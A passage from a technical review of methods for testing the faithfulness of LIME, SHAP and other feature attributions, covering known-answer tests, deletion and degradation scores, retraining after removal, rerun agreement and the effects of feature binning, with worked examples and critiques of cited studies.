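A 2023 study applied the idea to tables and added precision and Kendall's $\tau$ as measures. It covered 14 public data sets and 35 transparent models: decision trees, linear and logistic regressions, and naive Bayes classifiers, which treat the features as independent and multiply one probability per feature. The researchers tested four explanation methods: LIME; SHAP; LINDA-BN, which fits a network of dependencies between variables near the instance; and ACV, which looks for the smallest set of features that is enough to fix the prediction. For SHAP, they used versions specific to trees and linear models where those existed, not KernelSHAP. They ran the methods that use random sampling five times per instance and averaged the results.

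The true features of a decision tree were those on the path that the instance took. For the other models, the researchers counted a feature as important if its weight was in the top 5% of the range between the smallest weight and the largest. They applied the same cut-off to the attributions. Averaging the published results over the seven classification data sets gives the following:

| Classifier | LIME precision | LIME recall | LIME $\tau$ | SHAP precision | SHAP recall | SHAP $\tau$ |
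|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Logistic regression | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

Neither method was better in every case, and the results varied more than the averages suggest. On a census data set about income, LIME had perfect precision and recall for the logistic regression but scored 0.15 on both for naive Bayes. The study concluded that features with high LIME or SHAP attributions are generally relevant, but that users can't assume the list is complete or the ranking correct. The claim about relevance seems too generous for LIME on naive Bayes, where precision was 0.06 on COMPAS, a data set about reoffending.

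Recall should be reported with precision. For a decision tree that classified mushrooms, LINDA-BN had a recall of 1.00 but a precision of only 0.05, because it gave similar scores to many features.

The cut-off on explanation length accounts for much of the low recall on decision trees. On the census data, LIME's precision for the tree was 0.95 and its recall was 0.15. Dividing precision by recall shows that there were about six features on the tree's path for every one LIME reported. An explanation that short would have left out most of the path even if LIME had ranked the features perfectly.

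The answer key for logistic regression is a bigger problem because the study ranked features by the size of their coefficients, which are the same for every instance. Suppose the score is $0.7x_1+0.3x_2$, both features have an average of zero, and an instance has $x_1=0.1$ and $x_2=2$. By coefficient, $x_1$ is more important, but it contributes only 0.07 to this score, while $x_2$ contributes 0.6. SHAP for linear models reports exactly these contributions, so its ranking would be wrong according to the study's key. The researchers acknowledge that SHAP values measure something other than coefficients. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) makes the general objection that such a key ignores the instance, although the explanation is supposed to be local.

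*Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) also found that LIME agreed with logistic regressions better than SHAP did on average, but that rank agreement was low for both methods on several data sets. LIME may have done better only because its coefficients resemble the regression's more than SHAP values do.

The key for naive Bayes is also debatable. It scores a feature by the difference between the probabilities of its value under the two classes, whereas naive Bayes multiplies ratios. A value with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.001 changes the odds by a factor of 20, and one with 0.9 and 0.6 changes them by a factor of 1.5, but the second has a much larger difference. SHAP did far better than LIME by the same key, so the key probably doesn't fully explain LIME's poor results. The researchers attribute them to LIME's linear surrogate, which fits the curved relationships in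 naive Bayes poorly. They add that LIME does better on categorical features, and it was perfect for linear regressions on the two data sets that had only discrete features. But the mushroom data are also entirely discrete, and LIME's precision for naive Bayes there was 0.06.

### A classifier that switches between formulas

Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, used a classifier-like function that reads different features in different parts of the input space. Its six features are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1:

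$$f(x)=\begin{cases}x_1+x_2 & \text{if } x_6\le 0\\ x_3+x_4 & \text{if } x_6>0\end{cases}$$

For an instance with a negative $x_6$, the correct features are $x_1$ and $x_2$, and changing $x_3$ or $x_4$ has no effect on the output. Amoukou and Brunel took the two features with the largest attributions and counted how many were correct over 50 runs. They used LIME's default settings. For SHAP they used exact Shapley values, so any errors could not come from too few samples. They repeated the test with squares and roots in the formulas, and with products of features.

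| Method | Sums | Squares and roots | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| Local Shapley values | 41% | 30% | 44% |
| LOCO | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |

LOCO measures how much worse predictions become without a feature, averaged over the whole data set, so it gives every instance the same explanation. Both local methods did about as well as this global one, or worse. R-LOCO, Amoukou and Brunel's own method, groups instances for which leaving out each feature has similar effects, and averages those effects within each group.

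LIME's result roughly matches what Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for wide kernels predicts, because the formula averages over all values of the other columns, including $x_6$. In half the copies $x_1$ is active and $x_3$ is not, and in the other half the reverse is true. LIME therefore treats the first four features alike and should find the right two about half the time.

For the Shapley values, the arithmetic is short enough to do by hand. If $x_6$ joins the group before $x_3$, then $x_3$ adds nothing. If $x_6$ joins later, $x_3$ is active for half the background and adds half its value. Averaging over all orders, for an instance with a negative $x_6$, gives

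$$\phi_1=\tfrac34x_1,\qquad \phi_3=\tfrac14x_3,\qquad \phi_6=\tfrac14(x_1+x_2-x_3-x_4)$$

with $x_2$ treated like $x_1$ and $x_4$ like $x_3$. Take $x_1=0.1$, $x_2=0.2$, $x_3=0.8$ and $x_4=0.4$. The output is 0.3, and the largest positive attribution, 0.2, goes to $x_3$, which the function ignores for this instance. Amoukou and Brunel prove a more general theorem: even with independent features, a local Shapley value can give weight to a feature that plays no part in the instance's region or in drawing the boundaries between regions.

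The formulas confirm the fault but not its reported size. Active features get three times the weight of inactive ones, so ranking the features by these values, with $x_6$ left out, puts the right features in about 80% of the top two places. It is hard to see how exact Shapley values could have scored 41%. Until someone repeats the experiment, the theorem is stronger evidence against Shapley values than the 41% figure is.

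The answer key is also open to question. Amoukou and Brunel left $x_6$ out of the scoring because it also matters globally, but flipping its sign changes the output from $x_1+x_2$ to $x_3+x_4$, so a person who wants to know what could have changed this prediction needs to know about $x_6$. Some weight on $x_3$ is also correct by the definition of a Shapley value, which counts groups of features that leave out $x_6$. That weight still misleads readers who take the attribution as a list of what the function used here, as most people would.

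The test suited R-LOCO because the method's groups correspond to the function's two regions. Amoukou and Brunel themselves give a function, $x_2$ multiplied by the sign of $x_1$, whose regions the basic version of R-LOCO can't separate.

### What the data contain and what the classifier uses

In the tests so far, the tester knew how the classifier worked. In many benchmarks, the tester instead plants a pattern in synthetic data, trains a network on it, and treats the pattern as the correct explanation. But the network may not use the pattern. Suppose someone adds a faint 3 kHz tone to every "faulty" bearing window and trains a network to recognise faults. If the network learns to detect the ball strikes and ignores the tone, a faithful explanation will leave the tone out and be marked wrong, while an unfaithful one that highlights the tone will get full marks. *AttributionLab* (2023) raises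 this objection against synthetic data sets in general. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) gives an example in which a trained model's decision surface disagrees with the importance scores derived from the data. We then can't tell from a low score whether the explanation or the model is at fault.

Recent benchmarks still score explanations this way. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) trains networks on tables with 20 features, most of them noise in the simplest version, and derives the right attributions from the function that generated the labels. It scores explanations only for test instances that the network classified correctly, between about 840 and 921 out of 1,000. This removes the most obvious mismatches between the network and the function, but a network can still reach the right class in a different way from the function.

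Scoring an explanation against the data makes sense if the user wants to learn about the world and the classifier is only a tool for that. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) tested LIME and SHAP this way on 81 data sets. On average, both recovered the direction and strength of the real effects well, and SHAP did better than LIME. But in the worst cases the scores fell to about 0.5, which for direction is no better than guessing. These scores measure the classifier and the explanation together, so they aren't estimates of faithfulness.

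Human annotations have a similar weakness. *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) cites experiments on medical images in which networks relied on different features from those the annotators considered important. An explanation's agreement with the annotators would have measured its plausibility rather than its faithfulness to the network.

One way to make sure that the known answer describes the classifier is to check the classifier's behaviour separately. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. "Snow" became a known answer only after they ran the classifier on 60 more photographs and found that it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

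Another way to get a known answer is to build the network by hand. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) pairs synthetic data sets with handmade networks that each have one awkward behaviour, much as programmers write small tests for single functions. In one network, a yes/no feature cancels the effect of a numeric feature, as a fever-reducing drug might make a normal temperature uninformative. In another, the weight of a numeric feature depends on a category. The tests also revealed a discrepancy in how a popular software library implemented an attribution method, a kind of error that would be very hard to notice on a classifier whose workings are unknown.

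A third way is to keep the trained network and measure what it responds to. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues build synthetic images, tables and time series from parts that they can remove cleanly, and define the right attribution for a part as the change in the trained model's output when that part is removed. Since they designed the data, removal does not create impossible inputs. They tested nine methods and found significant limitations. The right attribution reflects whatever the model has learned, but removing one part at a time misses redundancy. If a classifier outputs "faulty" when either the crest factor or the kurtosis is high, and both are, removing either one alone leaves the output unchanged, so both get a ground-truth importance of zero. The greedy method failed on Ribeiro and colleagues' decision trees for much the same reason.

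### Does an easy case tell us anything about a hard one?

The main objection to known-answer tests is that their classifiers may not resemble the ones people deploy. The 2023 study concedes that success on a simple transparent model does not imply success on a more complicated one. A handmade network with one behaviour is even further from a network trained on thousands of vibration records.

Transparent models can also be competitive on real data. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, trained classifiers on a US health survey of 442,067 people to recognise past heart attacks. Their transparent model, an explainable boosting machine, adds up one learned curve per feature plus some terms for pairs of features. It was about as accurate as the best boosted trees and neural networks.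 They then explained it with LIME and KernelSHAP and compared the results with the model's own importances. KernelSHAP's $\tau$ rose from 0.72 with 25 explanation samples to 0.87 with 500. LIME's stayed at about 0.63 regardless of the number of samples, and about six of its ten strongest features were also among the model's ten strongest.

That test uses a realistic classifier, but it is a weak test of *local* faithfulness. The comparison was with importances for the whole data set, so errors on individual people could cancel out and go unnoticed. The comparison also favours SHAP, because the Shapley values of an additive model with independent features are the model's own feature contributions, measured from their averages.

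The usual reply to the objection is that if LIME and KernelSHAP misreport a function of six independent features, there is no reason to expect them to do better with hundreds of correlated ones. I find this convincing for the piecewise function, where LIME fails because its default kernel averages across regions with different formulas. Decision trees and many neural networks also have such regions, and the kernel averages across those too.

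A classifier that is easy for a person to read can still be hard to explain with LIME. A single decision tree's output jumps abruptly, while a forest of a thousand trees averages many small jumps into a smoother output, which a linear surrogate may fit better. So a failure on a transparent model is strong evidence that LIME will fail on a deployed classifier only if the known answer is correct and the deployed classifier shares the property that caused the failure.

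The test resembles the deployed system more closely if testers keep the real feature-computing step and replace only the classifier. For the bearing pipeline, they could compute the same statistics from the same recordings, substitute the rule "faulty if the crest factor exceeds 5", and run LIME with the settings used in practice. The statistics then have their real correlations and ranges. This substitution is easy for named columns, but raw signals need a transparent classifier that reads sequences, such as a shapelet classifier, which looks for short stored patterns. If no transparent substitute is close enough, testers have to use tests without a known answer, which can rank methods differently. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022), a simple gradient method recovered most kinds of planted words reasonably well but came last on most scores that don't use a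 known answer.

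## Testing an explanation when the answer is unknown

Nobody has a list of the features a deployed classifier used, so testers évaluate attributions indirectly. They check for effects that should occur if the attribution is faithful. For example, removing a highly rated feature should lower the prediction. Different tests check for different effects, and their results can disagree.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives a small example. A classifier takes four yes/no features, all present in the instance, and gives its predicted class a probability of 1. (The paper uses scores from 0 to 20, rescaled here to probabilities.) Removing one feature at a time lowers the probability by 0.6, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05. The paper then scores three attributions on three tests. Infidelity is the mean squared error between an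 attribution's four values and those four drops. Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability after removing the two top-rated features, and sufficiency is the drop when only those two remain.

| Attribution | Infidelity (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.15, 0.1, 0.05 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.064 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
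| 0.1, 0.05, 0.2, 0.15 | 0.070 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

Each attribution does better on one test. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but its top two features alone give the class a probability of only 0.05, because the features work in combination. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the results differ because attributions come without a stated meaning and each test assumes a different one, not because of measurement error. One therefore has to decide what the reader will take the numbers to mean before choosing a test.

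### Surrogate R²

Local fit is the test that takes the least computation for LIME, because LIME already has the outputs the test needs. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), on energy systems, is typical of current practice. It averages $R^2$ over its test cases and takes a high value to show that LIME's coefficients represent the model's local behaviour well.

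A surrogate's fit is weak evidence of whether its explanation is right. The sepia photographs described earlier show that a surrogate can fit perfectly and still miss the reason for a prediction. A surrogate can also identify the right features with only a mediocre fit. An earlier example used a rule that requires both a high crest factor and a high RMS. A linear surrogate fitted to the four combinations of high and low values, weighted equally, correctly treats the two features alike, but its $R^2$ is only 0.67 because no linear function can reproduce an "and".

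The score also depends on which altered copies the tester uses. A surrogate with as many components as copies can usually reproduce even random outputs, so the test should use copies that the surrogate was not fitted to. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) draws a separate set for the test. On that set, $R^2$ can be negative if the surrogate does worse than a constant.

The measured fit also depends on the region tested. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) measured the fit of LIME's surrogates within circles of increasing radius on a two-dimensional data set shaped like two half-moons. The fit was significantly worse in small circles than in large ones. A tester could therefore improve the score by widening the circle, even though the explanation is supposed to describe the area immediately around the instance.

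Local fit is a poor way to compare LIME with KernelSHAP, because LIME fits its surrogate to do well on this kind of score. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* (Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi, 2021) compares the two on a random forest that predicts caffeine consumption from ten features. For one person, local fit (measured by agreement on the class instead of $R^2$) was 0.762 for LIME and 0.375 for SHAP, but SHAP's top four features were a better guide than LIME's to which changes would bring that person to the decision boundary.

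A low $R^2$ is still a useful warning. It means that a linear model can't describe the classifier well in the sampled region, so each coefficient averages over different behaviours.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test queries the classifier instead of the surrogate. The tester replaces the features from highest to lowest attribution and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. If the attribution is good, the probability should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the curve. An insertion test starts with every feature replaced and restores them in the same order, so a large area is good. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the two by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area.

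Both tests require a replacement value, and the choice can determine which explanation scores best. Suppose a linear classifier computes $3x_1+x_2$ for an instance with $x_1=0.1$ and $x_2=2$. Replacing $x_1$ with zero lowers the output by 0.3, and replacing $x_2$ with zero lowers it by 2, so $x_2$ should rank first. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 instead changes the output by an average of 1.5 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$, so $x_1$ should rank first. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that, for linear models in general, the best attributions are the coefficients multiplied by the feature values when features are replaced with zeros, and the coefficients alone when noise is added.

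On a linear classifier, a deletion test that replaces features with their averages favors KernelSHAP for a reason unrelated to faithfulness. Replacing a feature with its average changes the classifier's output by $w_i(x_i-\bar{x}_i)$, which is exactly the feature's Shapley value. The test will therefore never rank another method above exact Shapley values.

Picard and colleagues also tested more than 15 attribution methods on an image network, using over 2,000 photographs. The deletion ranking changed greatly with the replacement values. The insertion ranking was much steadier, but this was because 80% of the insertion score came from images far from anything in the training data. The test starts from an image with no real content, so it mostly gives high scores to methods that quickly bring the network back to familiar inputs. None of the usual replacements both removed the information and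 kept the images realistic. The network even predicted classes confidently for most images made up entirely of replacement values.

Step size matters most for raw signals. If the test replaces single samples, it scatters isolated zeros through the record and creates jumps that the classifier may react to. An attribution method that scores whole segments will produce fewer jumps than one that scores each sample. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) therefore removes the same fixed window at each step for every method, to avoid favouring any method's resolution. Curves with different step sizes or from different explanation spaces are not directly comparable.

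The tester also has to choose which output to follow. Normally this is the probability of the class that the classifier originally predicted, even if another class overtakes it during the test. When the classifier is very confident, a large change in its underlying score (the log-odds) barely changes the probability. If the log-odds fall from 10 to 5, the probability only falls from 0.99995 to 0.993, and the deletion curve looks flat. Following the log-odds avoids this.

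Finally, a good score means less if someone has optimised for it. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* proposes finding attributions by directly optimising the areas under these two curves. That is reasonable if the curves measure what the user wants to know, but they can't then serve as independent evidence that the attributions are faithful.

### Correlation between attribution and output change

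Deletion curves mostly test the order of the features, while a correlation test also uses the attributions themselves. The power-signal study hides each window of the signal separately, records the drop in probability, and computes the rank correlation between those drops and the attributions. Shanklin and colleagues include another version in their comparison, which replaces random, fixed-size groups of features and correlates the change in output with the sum of each group's attributions.

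Hiding one window at a time misses redundancy, as in the earlier example where either a high crest factor or a high kurtosis was enough. Hiding two or more windows together can reveal it, but then the group size must also be chosen. Correlation also ignores scale, so attributions that are all ten times too large still get a perfect score, an error that infidelity would detect.

Some papers check only whether the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that methods built to have this property pass trivially. KernelSHAP is one of them, so the check can reveal a bug in its software but can't show whether the individual attributions are right.

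### When opposite effects cancel

A single before-and-after comparison can also mislead because opposite effects cancel. Suppose one attribution method ranks two signal points highest, with effects of +0.3 and −0.3 on the probability, and another method picks two points with effects of +0.05 each. Removing the first pair together leaves the probability unchanged, while removing the second pair changes it by 0.1. The second method therefore scores higher on the raw difference, although it missed the two most influential points.

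Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, propose removing the points one at a time, in order of absolute attribution, and adding up the size of every change:

$$\text{CPD}=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big\lVert F(x_k)-F(x_{k+1})\big\rVert_1$$

Here $x_k$ is the signal after $k$ removals, $F$ gives the probabilities of all classes, and the double bars denote the sum of the absolute changes across classes. CPD stands for cumulative prediction difference. If we track only one class's probability, the first pair now scores 0.6 and the second 0.1.

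They showed the effect on a network that predicts deaths from hospital records, using integrated gradients, which accumulates the network's sensitivity to each point along a path from a baseline to the input. Ranking the points by signed attribution puts those that push in the same direction at the top. After the top 10% of points were masked, the network kept 85.5% of its predictions with the signed ranking and 97.4% with a ranking by absolute attribution, so the signed ranking does better on the usual test. The absolute ranking did better on CPD over 50 points, at 0.342 against 0.248, although the two rankings used the same attributions and differed only in the order of removal. LIME scored 0.071 on the same measure.

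CPD never subtracts anything, so an order that makes the prediction swing up and down can inflate the score. Jang and colleagues warn against using the signs to arrange such an order. Their own new attribution method has the best CPD on these data, but older masking methods lead on the older measures, so the ranking depends heavily on the choice of measure.

### The degradation score

A steep deletion curve may only mean that the replacement value disrupts the classifier wherever one puts it. The degradation score controls for this by running the deletion test twice, once starting with the most relevant features and once starting with the least relevant:

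$$\text{DS}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(P^{\text{least}}_i-P^{\text{most}}_i\big)$$

$P_i$ is the probability of the class after step $i$, and $m$ is the number of steps. The score lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose removing the most relevant parts of a bearing window takes the probability of "faulty" to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and removing the least relevant parts takes it to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The gaps are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5, so the score, their mean, is 0.43. If removing the least relevant parts had also given 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the score would be 0, although the ordinary deletion curve would be unchanged. A negative score means the features rated least relevant had more effect than those rated most relevant.

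### Scores that depend on the class

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, found that this score can reflect the predicted class and the replacement value as much as the attribution. They trained two kinds of network on four public time-series datasets and explained 300 series per class. Four of their five attribution methods used gradients, and the fifth, feature occlusion, replaced parts of the series and recorded the change in output. To test the attributions, they replaced 2% of each series at a time, up to half, using six strategies that included zero, random noise, a flipped sign and a local average. They also tried constants from −2 to 2.

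To expose differences between classes, they subtract a penalty from the average score. With two classes, the penalty is half the gap between the class averages:

$$\text{DS}_c=\overline{\text{DS}}-\tfrac12\,\big|\overline{\text{DS}}_1-\overline{\text{DS}}_0\big|$$

If the classes have equal numbers of instances, this is simply the average of the worse class, and one can work out the better class's average from the two published figures. For feature occlusion on one of the networks, InceptionTime, this gives:

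| Data set and replacement | Overall average | Worse class | Better class |
|---|---|---|---|
| FordA, zero | 0.205 | −0.001 | 0.41 |
| FordB, zero | 0.103 | 0.015 | 0.19 |
| Wafer, zero | 0.278 | 0.016 | 0.54 |
| Wafer, random noise | −0.204 | −0.419 | 0.01 |

With zeros, almost the entire score comes from one class, so the average depends on the mix of classes in the test set. The average would be about 0.37 if 90% of the FordA series came from that class and about 0.04 if 10% did, with no change in the quality of the attributions.

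On Wafer, the same attributions can also look good or harmful depending on the replacement. With the other network, ResNet, feature occlusion scored 0.329 on Wafer with a local average, 0.138 with zeros and −0.164 with noise. The choice of constant had a similar effect. For feature occlusion on FordB with InceptionTime, the class-adjusted score was 0.039 when the constant was 0.5 and −0.076 when it was −1. The strategies with the best averages often had the largest gaps between classes. The penalty had less effect on the fourth data set, which has seven classes, but averaging over all pairs of classes may hide some of the differences.

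Baer and colleagues think this happens because the classifier associates certain replacement values with a class. For example, a bearing classifier might treat flat stretches as a sign of a healthy machine. Replacing values with zeros would then push any window towards "healthy". If the window was originally classified as faulty, the order of removal matters, because erasing the ball strikes first changes the prediction sooner. If it was classified as healthy, the probability stays high in either order and the score is near zero, whether the attribution is right or wrong. A score near zero in one class is therefore weak evidence against the attributions. The remedy is to report each class separately and include replacements that push predictions towards different classes.

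Four data sets and two kinds of network are too few to show how common the problem is. But an earlier study that the paper cites fits the pattern. On most data sets, none of that study's 16 replacement strategies changed the predicted class for more than about 60% of the series.

### Degradation scores compared with known answers

The same group followed this up with synthetic data in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025). They generated noise with 150 time points and planted one pattern (a level shift, pulse, sine wave or trend) at a random position. In four data sets, the pattern was twice as strong in class 1 as in class 0, and in the other four it was twice as long. They then scored three attribution methods with the degradation score and by how well the attributions located the planted pattern. On the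 second measure, random attributions get 0 and perfect ones get 1.

The class whose explanations scored better on location usually scored worse on degradation. Class 1 did better on location in seven of the eight data sets, while class 0 had the higher degradation scores in six. For feature occlusion on ResNet with sine waves of different strengths, the weak waves had a location score of 0.31 and a degradation score with zeros of 0.56, while the strong waves had scores of 0.68 and 0.23. Within each class and data set, the average rank correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

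This may be partly because the test removed 30 points from class 0 and 60 from class 1 in the data sets with patterns of different lengths, so the two classes' curves covered different amounts of deletion. But large differences also appeared in the data sets with patterns of different strengths, where both classes lost 60 points.

We can't tell from the disagreement which score is wrong about the *classifier*, because the known answer is where the pattern lies in the data. A network might recognise a level shift from its two edges and ignore the middle. A faithful attribution would then mark only the edges and get a poor location score. Baer and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Their results do show that we can't treat a high degradation score as evidence that the attribution has found the pattern that distinguishes the classes, though a maintenance engineer would probably want to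 use it that way.

### A fidelity score that reads backwards

Even a simple deletion score can mislead if the reader doesn't check its direction. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, trained classifiers to predict levels of malnutrition in Madagascar from 83 features and audited their explanations on 30 test instances. They replaced the top $k$ features with their averages and defined fidelity as

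$$F_k(x)=1-\frac{|f(x)-f(x_{\setminus k})|}{|f(x)|+\epsilon}$$

where $x_{\setminus k}$ is the altered input and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The fraction is the relative change in the prediction. A score of 1 therefore means that the prediction did not move at all.

| Classifier and method | 3 features removed | 10 | 41 | 82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
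| XGBoost, LIME | 0.622 | 0.621 | 0.621 | 0.620 |
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.839 | 0.734 | 0.703 | 0.735 |
| Neural network, LIME | 0.984 | 0.957 | 0.773 | 0.734 |

The paper's text reverses the meaning of the score, taking a value near 1 to mean that removing the top features noticeably shifts the prediction. It therefore treats LIME's score of 0.984 on the neural network as a sign that LIME's top three features were important. By the formula, however, removing them changed the prediction by only 1.6% on average, while removing KernelSHAP's top three changed it by 16%. With 82 of the 83 features removed, the change is about 27% for both methods, but this agreement is almost inevitable because so little of the original input is left.

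The results for XGBoost, a program that builds ensembles of decision trees, are harder to interpret. Removing three features changed the prediction by 38%, and removing 79 more made no further difference. Ralinirina and colleagues attribute this to an overconfident model and conclude that the score can no longer distinguish good explanations from bad ones. The model may instead rely on only a few features, which both methods found. We can't tell which from the published figures, because the test has no control, such as removing three low-ranked features. A score near 1 for that control would mean the explanations had passed, while another 0.62 would mean the score is insensitive to the explanation.

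The flat line is hard to attribute to the explanations for two more reasons. For some instances, the version of SHAP used for trees assigned zero to every feature, so its "top three" were arbitrary. Also, 0.62 is an average, so it could mean that every prediction changed by 38%, or that 38% of them collapsed and the rest did not change. Individual scores would show which happened.

The direction of the fidelity score also affects the paper's "Trust Score", which averages fidelity and a measure of robustness to noise. For the neural network, LIME has a Trust Score of 0.812 and SHAP 0.729. If fidelity were the relative change itself, so that influential features raised the score, LIME would get about 0.43 and SHAP about 0.47, reversing their order.

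### Retraining after removal

None of these deletion tests can fully separate the effect of losing information from the effect of giving the classifier inputs unlike its training data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain") to try to separate them. The tester computes attributions for every training and test instance, removes, say, the top 10% of features from each, trains a new classifier on the altered data and measures its accuracy. The altered test inputs now resemble the data the classifier was trained on. If its accuracy still falls sharply, the removed features carried information that the remaining ones could not replace.

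The paper illustrates this with 16 features, only four of them informative, and a deliberately bad ranking that puts those four last. With retraining, accuracy held until all twelve uninformative features were gone, which correctly exposed the ranking as bad. Without retraining, accuracy fell before any informative feature was removed.

Retraining, however, means that the test examines a different classifier. Suppose the original used only the crest factor, and the kurtosis carries nearly the same information. A faithful attribution ranks the crest factor first, but after its removal the retrained classifier can use the kurtosis instead, so accuracy barely falls and the attribution gets a bad score. The procedure also takes a lot of computation, since each method and each share of removed features needs its own training run. It scores a method over a whole data set, so it can't validate the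 explanation of a single prediction.

The removed positions can also reveal the class. If attributions for faulty windows always mark ball strikes, the gaps will follow the rhythm of the strikes, and a new classifier can learn to recognise the gaps. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes this problem, called class information leakage. It also describes ROAD, a variant that replaces the missing parts with noisy interpolated values to make the gaps harder to detect.

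Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found a more basic problem in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*: blurring finished attribution maps improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81, even though blurring can't add any information about the classifier. The likely reason is that blurring makes the removed area less scattered. When they removed a random half of each bird photograph, accuracy after retraining was 71% for scattered pixels and 28% for one solid block, because neighbouring pixels can fill in for a missing pixel but not for a missing block. Neighbouring samples in a vibration record also resemble each other, so segment-based explanations may have the same advantage there.

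They also give a two-feature proof that the ROAR score can improve when attributions carry less information about the model. The correct label always equals the first feature, and the second feature is random and irrelevant. Some attributions rank the first feature highest and others the second, and this ranking reveals something about the model behind each attribution. Always ranking the first feature highest destroys that information but improves the score, because removing the top-ranked feature now always removes the one that determines the label. Retraining thus mostly measures which features carry information about the label, and the original classifier may not have used those features.

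### Rerun agreement

The simplest test is to run the method again on the same instance. Amparore and colleagues did this 50 times and compared the sets of reported features. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of features that appeared in both by the number that appeared in at least one. If two four-feature explanations share three features, the score is 3/5. They applied the test to 100 instances from each of four data sets. SHAP was slightly more consistent than LIME on average, but both had some very unstable cases. Neural networks and support vector machines were the hardest classifiers to explain consistently.

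This measure ignores the size and sign of the attributions. LIME reports at most ten features by default, so with ten engineered statistics every run reports all ten, and agreement is perfect however much the coefficients vary. KernelSHAP, which is exact for ten features, doesn't vary between runs.

The energy-systems paper compares the coefficients themselves. It takes the distance of each run's coefficients from their average, divides by the length of the average, and subtracts the mean result from 1. Large coefficients can hide instability in small ones. If the crest factor always gets a coefficient of 0.8 and the kurtosis alternates between +0.05 and −0.05, the score is 0.94, even though kurtosis raises the prediction in half the explanations and lowers it in the other half. Reporting a noise floor, which is how far each attribution moves when only the random seed changes, is more informative.

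### Which test catches which mistake

| Test | Mistake it can catch |
|---|---|
| $R^2$ on new copies | A linear surrogate that doesn't describe the classifier in the sampled region |
| Deletion and insertion curves | Top-ranked features that the prediction doesn't depend on |
| Correlation with output changes | Attributions that don't follow the sizes of the effects |
| Cumulative prediction difference | Influential features overlooked because their effects cancel |
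| Degradation score | A drop that the replacement value causes wherever it goes |
| Degradation score for each class | A good average that comes from only one class |
| Retraining after removal | A drop caused by unfamiliar inputs instead of lost information |
| Rerun agreement | An explanation that depends on the random seed |

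## How encoding and binning a feature change its attribution

A noise floor also helps judge the effect of deliberate changes to the input representation. The smallest such change affects a single column, such as replacing exact ages with age ranges or splitting an occupation into yes/no columns. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, points out that people usually make these choices for reasons unrelated to explanation and rarely record them with the explanations they affect.

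Some recodings of a feature should not change its attribution. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) lists as a desirable property that a temperature gets the same attribution in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. In *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021) prove that Shapley values don't change under any smooth, reversible recoding of individual features, as long as the classifier's outputs stay the same. Binning isn't reversible, because once 31 and 39 have both become "30 to 39", they can't be told apart. The outputs may therefore change, along with the explanation.

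### Freezing the classifier or retraining it

One way to measure the effect of binning is to freeze the trained classifier $f$ and bin its input with a step $q$, so that the pipeline computes $f(q(x))$. The alternative is to bin the training data too and train a new classifier. This is closer to what happens when a team redesigns its pipeline, but the new classifier may rely on different features, even for people whose binned age is close to their real age. Amoukou and colleagues note that even a reversible recoding generally leads to a different classifier after retraining.

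Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) used both designs in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*. In their main sensitivity experiments, they retrained XGBoost to predict who earned more than $50,000, using eight features from survey data on 46,144 people in Virginia. Binning moved age by up to 20 places in SHAP's ranking of the features. When age had been a person's most important feature, it often dropped three to five places. Its average attribution rose with the number of bins, as expected, since finer bins let the classifier use more of the information in age.

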